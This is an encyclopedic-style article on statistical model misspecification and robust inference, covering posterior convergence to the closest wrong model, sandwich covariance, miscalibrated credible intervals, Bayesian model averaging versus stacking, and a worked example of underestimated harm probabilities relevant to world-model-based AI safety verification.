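# Statistical model misspecification and robust inference

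## The assumption that one candidate model is true

Statistical model misspecification occurs when none of the probability distributions that an analyst considers generated the data. Most textbook inference assumes that one of them did and uses the data to find out which. Robust inference methods aim to give usable answers when this assumption fails, as it nearly always does. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, says that the assumptions behind Bayesian inference are almost never satisfied in practice, and repeats the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong.

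The candidate models are the distributions that the analyst considers. The true distribution, written P*, is the unknown distribution that generates the data. Realizability is the assumption that P* is among the candidates and that the analyst gives it positive prior probability.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let θ label a candidate. Its prior, π(θ), is the probability that the analyst gives it before seeing any data. Its likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that candidate θ gave to the data x that then arrived (a probability density, if x is a continuous quantity). Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the data:

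π(θ | x) = π(θ) p(x | θ) / Σ π(θ′) p(x | θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates, and becomes an integral when they form a continuum.

Suppose two candidate models of a coin have equal priors, one giving heads a probability of 50% and the other 80%. Three heads in a row have likelihood 0.125 under the 50% candidate and 0.512 under the 80% candidate, so the posterior probability of the 80% candidate is 0.512/0.637, or about 80%. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, neither candidate is true, but their posterior probabilities still sum to one, and after a thousand flips the 50% candidate's will be practically one. The calculation can't show that both candidates are false, because the denominator in Bayes' rule includes only the candidates on the list.

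The log loss of a candidate is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened:

log loss = −log p(x | θ)

With natural logarithms, a candidate's log loss is 0.69 if it gave the observed outcome a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the log of the posterior equals the log of the prior minus the total log loss, up to a constant, so Bayesian updating keeps a running total of log loss for each candidate. Jewson gives the usual reason for scoring models this way, which is that the log loss is the only scoring rule that is both local and proper. Local means that the loss depends only on the probability given to what was observed, and proper means that the expected loss is lowest for the distribution that generates the data.

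The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra log loss to expect from predicting with a distribution Q when P* generates the data:

KL(P* ‖ Q) = E[log P*(X) − log Q(X)], with X drawn from P*

The KL divergence is zero when Q equals P* and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping P* and Q changes its value. Nobody can compute it without knowing P*, but the term log P*(X) is the same for every candidate and cancels when two are compared. Data can therefore show which of two candidates is closer to the truth, but not how far away both are. The closest candidate is the one with the smallest KL divergence from P*, and statisticians have known since the 1960s that estimates generally settle there as data accumulate. In the coin example, the 50% candidate wins because its divergence from the true coin is 0.02 per flip, against 0.10 for the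 80% candidate.

### What more data can and cannot repair

An estimate can be wrong because the sample happened to be unrepresentative, but this sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. It can also be wrong because the analyst started from a poor prior. Data usually correct this too, because the prior contributes a fixed amount to the log odds while the data's contribution keeps growing. Suppose the coin is fair, but the analyst begins with odds of a million to one in favour of the 80% candidate. Each flip moves the log odds towards the fair candidate by 0.22 on average, so about 62 flips bring the odds back to even and a few hundred make the prior's influence negligible.

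Data usually correct a poor prior, but there are two exceptions. The first can occur when the candidates form a continuum, because some ways of spreading the prior over them keep the posterior from converging to the true distribution. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, call it a delicate problem to determine for which true distributions the posterior does converge. The second exception is a prior of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a candidate that starts at zero. For this reason, the statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese. Leaving the true distribution off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, so data can never correct this form of misspecification.

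White, Bandy and Portone (2026), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, generated data from a sine curve plus random noise, then fitted a straight line plus noise to 15, 50 and 250 data points. The model is misspecified because no straight line is a sine curve. As the sample grew, the posterior's 95% band around the fitted line narrowed, so an analyst who read its width as a measure of how much was left to learn would have been most confident with 250 points, even though the model still had the wrong form. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, object that this is the reverse of what scientists want from a statement of uncertainty, since a physicist does not become surer of a theory by seeing more of the same data that it fails to explain.

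Misspecification sometimes leaves traces. White and colleagues mention intervals that contain too few of the observations, and residuals (the gaps between data and fit) that lean to one side. An analyst who finds such traces can enlarge the model, but Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified. The analyst has no general way of knowing whether the enlarged model includes the truth.

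### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

In the 1990s the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified problems by how the true distribution relates to M, their name for the list of candidate models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) restates the scheme as follows.

In the M-closed setting, the true distribution is on the list of candidates (realizability), but the analyst does not know which one it is. In the M-complete setting, the analyst has a true model in mind but leaves it off the list and uses simpler models instead, perhaps because the true model is too slow to compute or too complicated to explain. In the M-open setting, the analyst knows that the true distribution is not on the list and cannot write it down for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

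Statisticians do not fully agree on where M-complete ends and M-open begins. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which no true model can even be conceived, so that it would be a mistake to assume that one exists. This definition separates the two classes clearly, but it excludes M-open problems from most theorems about large samples, which assume that some process generates the data. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) accordingly takes M-complete as its working assumption. Asking whether a model understates the true probability of harm also presupposes that a true probability exists. On the milder reading of M-open, P* exists but is out of reach.

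The scheme also leaves out what may be the most common case, in which an analyst wrongly believes the problem is M-closed. The calculations are the same as they would be if that belief were correct.

### Why the direction of the error matters for safety

A slightly wrong model is good enough for many purposes, such as forecasts where being sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low does no great damage. It may not be good enough when people use it to decide whether an action is safe.

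A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. In some proposals, such as the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a verifier uses a world model to prove that a system will keep the probability of harm below some limit. The proof holds relative to the world model, so it may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. Engineers who verify software are used to this limitation. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course on the subject, Katoen (2007) warned students that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

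Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the world model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. They also give a reason why model errors may do more damage in planning than in ordinary forecasting. A planner compares many possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome, so it can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. This can happen even if the model's errors are evenly balanced overall between optimism and pessimism.

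Average accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to ask for, or at least not enough. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, draws a similar line between prediction, which concerns what is likely to happen, and safety assurance, which must also cover what could happen when conditions change or rare events coincide. For a safety check, the property that counts is one-sided. A model Q errs on the safe side about a harmful event H when it gives H a probability at least as high as the true one:

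Q(H) ≥ P*(H)

If a model Q does not understate the probability of a harm H, and a verifier proves that Q(H) is below the limit, then the true probability is also below the limit, however inaccurate Q is in other respects. If Q does understate it, the verifier can approve a dangerous action even though its proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that a world model should, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate the effects that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm that a machine learning system could estimate from data, though the bounds they prove depend on the true theory having a positive prior.

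A model can easily err on the safe side every time by giving every action a 100% probability of harm, but it would then forbid everything. It is harder to keep the estimate above the true probability, yet close enough to be useful, without knowing P*.

### A device that receives shocks

A device receives shocks of size X, each independent of the others. Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance v. Most shocks are ordinary, but some come from a much wider distribution:

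P* = 0.95 · N(0, 1) + 0.05 · N(0, 25)

Researchers in robust statistics have used mixtures of this shape for decades. *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (2014) credits John Tukey with popularising them in 1960, and notes that he considered 3 a sensible standard deviation for the wide component. The standard deviation here is 5, which is a somewhat harsher case.

Harm occurs when X exceeds 6. About one in a billion ordinary shocks exceeds that threshold. For the wide component, 6 is 1.2 standard deviations out, and 11.5% of its shocks exceed it. The true probability of harm is thus 0.05 × 11.5%, or about 0.58%, one shock in 174.

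Now let the analyst's candidates be all the single normal distributions. None of them equals P*, and the closest is easy to find. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v has an expected log loss of

½ log(2πv) + E[X²] / (2v)

and this is smallest when v equals E[X²], which here is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2. Moving the mean away from 0 only adds to the loss. A theorem in *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) gives the general rule: the normal distribution closest to any P* in KL divergence is the one with the same mean and variance as P*. So the closest candidate is N(0, 2.2), with a standard deviation of 1.48. On that scale a shock of 6 is 4.05 standard deviations out, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.0026%, or one in 38,000. The best single normal distribution understates the risk by a factor of 220.

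More data reduce the sampling error but do not correct the estimated probability of harm, which converges to a figure 220 times too low. With a thousand shocks, the fitted variance typically falls between 1.9 and 2.5, and the estimated probability between 0.0007% and 0.0075%. With a hundred thousand shocks, the range for the probability narrows to between 0.0023% and 0.0029%.

Suppose a regulator will accept the device if each shock has less than a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The device passes by a wide margin under the fitted model, but it should fail. Over a thousand shocks, the chance of at least one harmful shock is 2.6% under the fitted model, but the true chance is 99.7%.

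It would be wrong to conclude that fitting a normal distribution always hides danger. Log loss punishes surprises heavily, and the rare wide shocks have already pulled the fitted variance up from about 1 to 2.2. But a single normal distribution has only one width, and this one is too wide for the ordinary shocks and too narrow for the others. Whether it errs on the safe side depends on where harm begins:

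| Harm is X above | True probability | Closest single normal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 8.9% | 2.3 times too high |
| 3 | 1.50% | 2.16% | 1.4 times too high |
| 4 | 1.06% | 0.35% | 3 times too low |
| 6 | 0.58% | 0.0026% | 220 times too low |
| 8 | 0.27% | 0.0000035% | 79,000 times too low |

The error changes direction at about 3.3. A safety engineer who tested the fitted model at a threshold of 3, where harmful shocks are common enough to count, would find it cautious and would not learn that it badly underestimates the risk at a threshold of 6.

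With enough shocks on record, counting those above 6 would reveal the problem, since a thousand shocks should include about six and the fitted model predicts none. But if only 50 are on record, there is a 75% chance that none exceeds 6.

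## Where estimates settle when every candidate is wrong, from the 1960s

In the shock example, the fitted variance settles at 2.2 as shocks accumulate, although the true distribution is not normal. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) gave an early general account of this behaviour for posteriors. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability concentrates on the model's closest candidates to the true distribution among those the prior allows. In 1967 the statistician Peter Huber studied the same question for maximum likelihood, which chooses the candidate with the highest likelihood. The econometrician Halbert White brought the subject to economists in 1982 with *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*.

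### Why the posterior moves to the closest candidate

Let θ* be the closest candidate and θ any other. By Bayes' rule, the log odds between the two after n observations are

log [π(θ | x) / π(θ* | x)] = log [π(θ) / π(θ*)] − Σ [loss(θ, xᵢ) − loss(θ*, xᵢ)]

If the observations are independent draws from P*, each term in the sum has the expected value

Δ = KL(P* ‖ θ) − KL(P* ‖ θ*)

which is positive because θ* is closer. The sum therefore grows in proportion to n, while its random fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n. With enough data the growth swamps the fluctuations, and the odds on θ shrink roughly like e^(−nΔ). The argument requires θ* to be closer than θ, but not to be true.

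In the shock example, the normal distribution with variance 5.64 assigns the right probability, 0.58%, to a shock above 6, but it is far too wide for ordinary shocks. Its expected log loss is 1.979 per shock, against 1.813 for N(0, 2.2), so Δ is 0.166. After a thousand shocks, the log odds have moved against it by an average of 166, with a typical fluctuation of 42. The posterior nearly rules it out in favour of N(0, 2.2), which understates the probability of a shock above 6 by a factor of 220.

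Berk also pointed out that more than one candidate may be closest to the truth, and that the posterior need not settle on any one of them. If a coin is fair and the only candidates give heads a probability of 40% and 60%, the two are equally far from the truth, and the log odds between them are 0.41 times the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 flips that difference is typically about a hundred, which puts almost all the posterior probability on one candidate. But the difference keeps returning to zero however long the flipping continues, and the posterior keeps shifting from near-certainty about one candidate to near-certainty about the other.

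When the candidates form a continuum, comparing them in pairs is not enough, because infinitely many poor candidates might together keep a large share of the probability. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, and found that it does so under mild conditions for exponential models, which include the normal distributions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. They require the prior to put enough probability near the closest candidate, and they limit the model's complexity, measured by how many convex sets of distributions it takes to cover the model. These two conditions also determine how fast the posterior concentrates. The posterior may not converge when such conditions are not met.

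The limit is sometimes what the analyst wanted. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, the analyst estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the noise is normal, but the posterior still converges to the true curve.

### The sandwich covariance

An analyst with n observations also needs to know how far the estimate is likely to be from θ*. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, a set of course notes, derives the answer step by step. Take a single parameter and write ℓ(θ) for the log likelihood of one observation, ℓ′ for its slope and ℓ″ for its second derivative. At the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the slopes sum to zero. If θ̂ is close to θ*, a straight-line approximation to the slopes gives

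0 ≈ Σ ℓ′(θ*) + (θ̂ − θ*) Σ ℓ″(θ*)

and therefore

θ̂ − θ* ≈ − Σ ℓ′(θ*) / Σ ℓ″(θ*)

The expected slope at θ* is zero, because θ* has the highest expected log likelihood of all the candidates. The numerator thus has mean zero and variance nK, where K is the variance of the slope for one observation. The denominator is close to −nJ, where J is the expected curvature, −E[ℓ″(θ*)]. Dividing gives

Var(θ̂) ≈ nK / (nJ)² = J⁻¹ K J⁻¹ / n

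Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. In Geyer's version of the metaphor, K is the ham between two pieces of bread. Only the spelled-out form on the right carries over to several parameters, where J and K are matrices.

If the true distribution is among the candidates, K equals J, and the sandwich reduces to the textbook variance, 1/(nJ). The equality comes from taking two derivatives of the identity that a probability density integrates to one. This derivation uses expectations under that same density, so the equality generally fails when P* is not a candidate. White used this to test for misspecification by estimating J and K from the data and checking whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

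### Credible intervals of the wrong width

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the target in 95% of repeated samples, and this percentage is its coverage. In a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters, the two usually agree once the sample is large. They agree because the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate with variance 1/(nJ), a result known as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

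Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior keeps this shape when the model is wrong. Near its peak, the log posterior is approximately a parabola with curvature nJ, so the posterior's variance is still 1/(nJ) and doesn't depend on K, the actual variability of the slopes. But the estimate now varies from sample to sample according to the sandwich formula. A credible interval for θ* is centred correctly but generally has the wrong width.

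Credible intervals from a wrong model can be too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart take candidates that are normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and let the true variance be σ². The credible interval has the same width whatever σ is. By the normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval covers the mean in about 67% of samples if σ is 2, and in more than 99.9% if σ is one half. Coverage approaches zero as σ grows and 100% as σ approaches zero.

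For the variance v in the shock example, the formulas are J = 1/(2v²) and K = Var(X²)/(4v⁴). At v = 2.2, the posterior's variance is 2v²/n, or 9.68/n. The sandwich variance is Var(X²)/n. To find it, note that a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v has a fourth moment of 3v², so the mixture's is

E[X⁴] = 3 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 625) = 96.6

Subtracting the square of 2.2 gives Var(X²) = 91.76. The estimate's actual standard deviation is therefore √(91.76/9.68) = 3.08 times the posterior standard deviation. A nominal 95% credible interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations to each side, which is 0.64 of the estimate's actual standard deviation. In large samples, the interval contains 2.2 about 48% of the time.

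With a thousand shocks and an estimate of exactly 2.2, the credible interval for the variance runs from 2.01 to 2.39, and an interval with the sandwich width runs from 1.61 to 2.79. The interval for the mean needs no correction, because J and K happen to agree for that parameter. A popular repair raises the likelihood to a power below 1 (the learning rate), but a power small enough to correct the interval for the variance would make the interval for the mean three times too wide. Jewson likewise notes that a single learning rate cannot in general match the sandwich covariance for all parameters.

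Later work has relaxed the conditions of the theorem. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) does not require Kleijn and van der Vaart's assumption that the posterior concentrates at a particular rate. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the usual smoothness assumptions on the likelihood for models in which the log likelihood and the log prior are both concave, meaning they never curve upwards. The expected log loss must still be smooth near the closest candidate. These results do not restore the coverage, since the posterior's variance still depends on J alone.

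### Müller's correction

A posterior with the wrong width also leads to worse decisions. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, compared posteriors by their risk, the average loss over repeated samples when decisions rely on them. He proposed replacing the ordinary posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance as its variance. In large samples, decisions about the closest candidate generally have lower risk when they use this artificial posterior. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, call it the sandwich posterior.

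How much the sandwich posterior helps depends on the loss. Under squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which is the same for both posteriors in large samples, so the sandwich posterior makes no difference. But suppose an engineer is estimating the variance of the shocks, and each unit of underestimation adds 19 times as much loss as a unit of overestimation. The best choice is then the 95th percentile of the posterior. With a thousand shocks, the engineer adds a safety margin of 0.16 to the estimate under the ordinary posterior and 0.50 under the sandwich posterior. With the smaller margin, the engineer's figure falls below the true variance of 2.2 in about 30% of samples instead of the intended 5%, and the expected loss is roughly twice as high.

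Other methods build the correction into the posterior. Jewson describes one that adjusts the curvature of the log likelihood, and another that replaces the log likelihood with a quadratic function of its slope. Both give the posterior the sandwich variance in large samples.

### The closest candidate as a basis for decisions

Müller's risk measures errors from the closest candidate, so his result is useful only if the decision depends on that candidate. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when it does. They set sampling error aside by assuming that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly. Their models have more equations than unknowns. For example, an economist might have several independent ways of estimating the average effect of a treatment, and a model under which they should all give the same answer. If the answers disagree,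 no value satisfies every equation. The pseudo-true value is then the one that minimises a weighted sum of squared violations, which here replaces the KL divergence as the measure of fit.

The treatment still has a true average effect, but the data alone cannot determine it, because any effect is compatible with any data without some restriction on how wrong the model might be. The disagreement between the answers puts a lower limit on the size of the misspecification, but the data set no upper limit.

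Andrews and colleagues then consider Bayesian decision-makers whose priors treat violations in all directions alike. The posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if they consider misspecification negligible a priori and continue to assume it is as small as possible even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. With seemingly small changes to the prior, the posterior no longer concentrates there. This is a strong reason not to treat the pseudo-true value as a stand-in for the truth by default.

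They offer an interval instead. It is centred on the pseudo-true value, and its width is proportional to the square root of the smallest violation that any parameter value can achieve, so a worse fit gives a wider interval. On average over any prior in their class, it contains the true parameter as often as it should, however large the misspecification. This guarantee assumes that errors have no preferred direction. If the same bias affected all the economist's estimates equally, the estimates would agree with one another, and the interval would be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

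### Average log loss and rare harms

For questions of safety, a further difficulty lies in how the KL divergence weighs events. If a model gives an event the probability q when the true probability is p, its extra expected log loss on the question of whether the event happens is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For a shock above 6, this comes to 0.025 per shock. Giving a fair coin a 39% chance of heads, a modest misjudgement, would add the same loss, even though the model understates the probability of the harm by a factor of 220. The extra loss is even smaller for rarer harms. If the true probability were one in a million and the model understated it by the same factor, the extra loss would be 0.0000044 per observation, which a tiny improvement in the fit to ordinary events would outweigh.

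Rare events can still have a large effect on which candidate is closest. The wide shocks, for example, raise the fitted variance to 2.2. Jewson warns that removing a single outlier, or slightly changing the tails of the model, can greatly change the inferences. But even when rare events strongly influence the estimate, the model's probabilities for them can still be wrong.

A wider interval does not solve the problem. After a thousand shocks, the upper end of the sandwich interval is a variance of 2.79, which still implies a 0.017% probability of harm, about 1/35 of the true figure. The sandwich covariance measures how far the estimate may be from the closest candidate, but does not measure how far that candidate is from P*. White himself noted that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Here it is consistent for the mean and variance of the shocks,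 but not for the probability of harm.

### Models whose error shrinks as data accumulate

A posterior from a wrong model can still converge to the truth if the model improves fast enough as data accumulate. Seizilles and Siebel (2026), in *Posterior Contraction under Misspecification and Heteroscedasticity in Non-Linear Inverse Problems*, prove this for problems of inferring an unknown function from its indirect effects. An example is inferring a fluid's initial state from measurements of its velocity at scattered times and places, using the Navier–Stokes equations. The forward map calculates the predicted measurements from the unknown function. Researchers often have to approximate this map because the exact one takes too long to compute or they do not know a quantity such as the viscosity exactly. They may also have to guess the variance of the measurement noise.

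The theorem concerns Gaussian process priors, which are probability distributions over functions, and normal measurement errors. With N measurements, nearly all the posterior probability comes to lie within a multiple of δ of the truth, where

δ = N^(−(α + κ)/(2α + 2κ + d))

Here α describes the smoothness of the functions the prior favours, κ describes how strongly the forward map smooths them, and d is the dimension of their domain. The distance is between predicted measurements. To extend the result to the unknown function itself, Seizilles and Siebel must also assume that functions with similar predicted measurements are themselves similar.

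The error in the forward map can be at most a small multiple of δ². If α + κ is 3 and d is 2, then δ² is N^(−3/4), so a hundredfold increase in data requires an approximation about 32 times more accurate. The relative error in the noise variances must meet a similar limit, unless the researcher overestimates all of them. In that case the error must still shrink to zero, but it can do so at any rate. Seizilles and Siebel compare this overestimation to using a learning rate slightly below 1, since both reduce the weight of the data.

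If the errors shrink more slowly than the theorem requires, the posterior still converges, but at a slower rate that depends on the larger of the two errors. A researcher who keeps using the same wrong viscosity has no guarantee of convergence. The analyst of the shocks has none either, because the distance between the mixture and the closest normal distribution stays the same no matter how many shocks are observed.

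## Averaging and combining wrong models, from the 1990s

An analyst who doesn't trust any single model can fit several and combine their predictions. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by that model's posterior probability. The method spread in the 1990s, when faster computers and new simulation algorithms made the calculations practical. Jennifer Hoeting and colleagues published a tutorial on it in 1999.

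With models M₁, …, M_K and data x, the averaged prediction for a new observation y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(Mₖ | x) p(y | x, Mₖ)

The weights p(Mₖ | x) come from Bayes' rule, with each model's marginal likelihood in place of the likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior for the model's parameters. This makes the weights sensitive to choices of prior that hardly affect the predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter estimated from the data to lie between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 are both practically flat over that range, but switching from the first to the second divides the model's weight relative to the others by about 100.

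If one of the models is true and the priors are right, Bayesian model averaging is the best way to combine them. If all the models are wrong, the weight of the model closest to the true distribution still generally approaches 1 as the sample grows. Averaging then amounts to selecting that model, even if a mixture of several would be much closer.

### Two candidates for the shocks

Suppose the analyst of the shocks considers only N(0, 1) and N(0, 25), with equal priors. The true distribution is a 95:5 mixture of these two, but model averaging does not produce that mixture.

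A shock of size x moves the log odds towards the narrow candidate by

½ log 25 − 0.48x² = 1.61 − 0.48x²

For an ordinary shock, x² averages 1, so the log odds move towards the narrow candidate by 1.13 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). For a wide shock, x² averages 25, and the log odds move 10.39 nats the other way. Since 95% of shocks are ordinary, the narrow candidate gains 0.95 × 1.13 − 0.05 × 10.39 = 0.55 nats per shock on average.

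After a thousand shocks, the log odds in favour of the narrow candidate are about 553, with a typical fluctuation of 145. The averaged probability of a shock above 6 is then the narrow candidate's, about one in a billion. The true figure is 0.58%, so averaging understates the risk by a factor of about six million. The single normal distribution with a fitted variance understated the risk by a factor of only 220, because its variance could increase to fit the larger shocks.

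Before any data arrive, the averaged estimate is half of the wide candidate's 11.5%, or 5.8%. This is ten times the true figure, so the error is on the safe side. After three ordinary shocks, the estimate is usually below the true figure.

With a different mix of shocks, averaging would overstate the probability of harm instead of understating it. If 12% of the shocks were wide instead of 5%, the weight would settle on the wide candidate, and averaging would put the probability at 11.5% when the truth was 1.4%. Because the weights settle on a single candidate, the long-run estimate is one in a billion when less than about 9.8% of the shocks are wide and 11.5% when more are.

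The early weights are very noisy. A single shock of 6 moves the log odds towards the wide candidate by 15.7, and it takes about 14 ordinary shocks to undo that. The wide candidate has the larger weight in about 16% of samples after ten shocks, about 12% after a hundred, and less than 0.1% after a thousand.

### Overconfident weights in biology, economics and neuroscience

Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from DNA often obtain posterior probabilities close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same species support different trees. Yang and Zhu (2018) investigated why in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. They simulated the DNA of four species that had all diverged at the same moment, then computed the posterior probabilities of the three possible trees in which the species branch off in pairs. All three trees were equally wrong, so the data gave no reason to prefer any of them.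 For each tree, the analysis also assumed that every site in the DNA evolves at the same rate, whereas the simulated rates varied.

In another simulation, one of the three trees was right, but the branch that distinguished it from the others was very short. The analysis again assumed equal rates. Yang and Zhu generated a thousand datasets of each length:

| DNA sites | No tree right: one tree gets over 99% | One tree right: a wrong tree gets over 99% |
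|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 77.3% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.9% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 97.0% | 0% |

When no tree was right, more data made it more common for an arbitrary tree to have a posterior probability near 100%. The method did eventually favor the right tree if there was one, but with 10,000 sites a wrong tree had a posterior above 99% in a sixth of the datasets. Yang and Zhu, who conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", found the same pattern with a fair coin and two candidate models, which give heads a probability of 42% and 60%. The 42% model is closer to the truth, but after a thousand flips the 60% model has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets.

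The weights polarise in this way when equally wrong models make different predictions even when each is fitted as well as possible. If the fitted models coincide, the weights vary between datasets but do not cluster at 0 and 1. That case is less harmful because the models lead to the same conclusions.

Yang and Zhu acknowledge that averaging could be defended by blaming users for leaving the true model off the list, but reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference. Adding the simultaneous split to the list, with a positive prior, would resolve the paradox. But biologists may find such a tree implausible, and the results would depend heavily on its prior probability.

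Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same behaviour in published research. They took a widely used model of the US economy, due to Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, and eight variants that each fix certain parameters. On the original data, one variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, and the base model, with which Smets and Wouters had continued their analysis, had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues then made a thousand artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original time series. In 35% of them, one model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five.

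In their other case, Oelrich and colleagues examined which of three brain regions receives the signal when people listen to speech. Data from 25 subjects gave one region a posterior probability of 1.00. When they resampled the subjects, a noticeable minority of the samples gave conclusive evidence for a different region. Resampling only approximates the variation between new datasets, but the conclusion should not reverse so easily if the evidence is as strong as the probabilities imply.

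They also derived what drives the instability when the models are linear regressions. Let σ² be the noise variance that both models assume, and r the ratio of the true noise variance to σ². Then the log of the ratio of the marginal likelihoods varies between samples with variance

r D²/σ² + r² F/2

Here D² is the sum of squared differences between the models' best predictions, and F measures the flexibility the two models do not share. Suppose two equally good models differ by half of σ in each of 100 predictions. Even if r is 1 and F is negligible, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, so odds of 150 to 1 in favour of either model are unremarkable. If the models understate the noise, r is above 1 and the odds vary more widely. A small set of very different models is therefore especially likely to produce overconfident weights, although analysts often choose such a set to represent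 their uncertainty.

### Stacking

David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992 to combine point predictions. It chooses the weights that predict best on observations that the models have not been fitted to. Wolpert's version, which Leo Breiman developed further in 1996, measures the quality of a prediction by its squared error. Yao and colleagues extended the method to whole predictive distributions. Their weights are non-negative, sum to one and maximise

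(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ]

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation i. Leaving out xᵢ matters because a flexible model could otherwise earn a high weight by fitting the very observation on which it is being scored.

The formula scores the combined prediction for each observation, whereas model averaging scores each model separately on the whole dataset. A model that predicts most observations poorly can still get some weight in stacking if it does well on the few that the other models predict poorly. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes a related contrast between a Bayesian mixture, which represents uncertainty about which single candidate to use for the entire sequence, and an elementwise mixture, which combines the candidates afresh for every observation.

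In the shock example, neither candidate has parameters to fit, so leaving an observation out does not change their predictions. The expected score is highest with a weight of 95% on the narrow candidate and 5% on the wide one, because the combination then equals the true distribution. Its expected log loss is 1.60 per shock, against 2.02 for the narrow candidate alone. With enough data, stacking recovers these weights and the correct probability of harm, 0.58%. After a thousand shocks, the wide candidate's weight usually lies between 3% and 7%, which puts the probability of harm between about 0.35% and 0.8%. After a hundred shocks, the typical error in that weight is 3 percentage points, more than half its correct value.

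Stacking can find the right weights only if the data include some of the rare shocks. There is an 8% chance that the first 50 shocks are all ordinary, and in that case stacking almost always gives the wide candidate a weight of zero. The estimated probability of harm is then one in a billion, the same as under averaging.

The data need not include any harm, however. A shock of 4 or 5 is far more probable under the wide candidate, so it raises that candidate's weight and the estimated probability of a shock above 6. This extrapolation depends on the wide candidate having the right shape. If the wide candidate is N(0, 9), with a standard deviation of 3 as Tukey used, stacking converges to a weight of about 8% for it and a probability of harm of 0.19%, a third of the true figure. For shocks above 8, the estimate is about a ninth of the true probability. Stacking is still much better than averaging,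 which again converges to the narrow candidate alone.

### Computing the weights and testing them

Applying the stacking formula directly requires refitting every model once for each observation. Yao and colleagues avoid most of this refitting by fitting each model once, to all the data, and drawing a sample of parameter values from its posterior. To approximate the posterior without observation i, they weight each draw θ by 1/p(xᵢ | θ), which cancels that observation's contribution. Because a few draws can have enormous weights, Yao and colleagues smooth the largest 20% of the weights by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values. If the distribution's estimated shape parameter exceeds 0.7, the approximation is unreliable, and they refit the model without that observation.

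In one of their simulations, the true distribution is N(3.4, 1), and the eight candidates are normal distributions with variance 1 and means from 1 to 8. Averaging converges to N(3, 1), the closest candidate, while stacking keeps a combination of candidates. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had a higher average log score on new data than averaging at all but the smallest sample sizes. Neither method can recover the true distribution, since no mixture of the candidates equals it.

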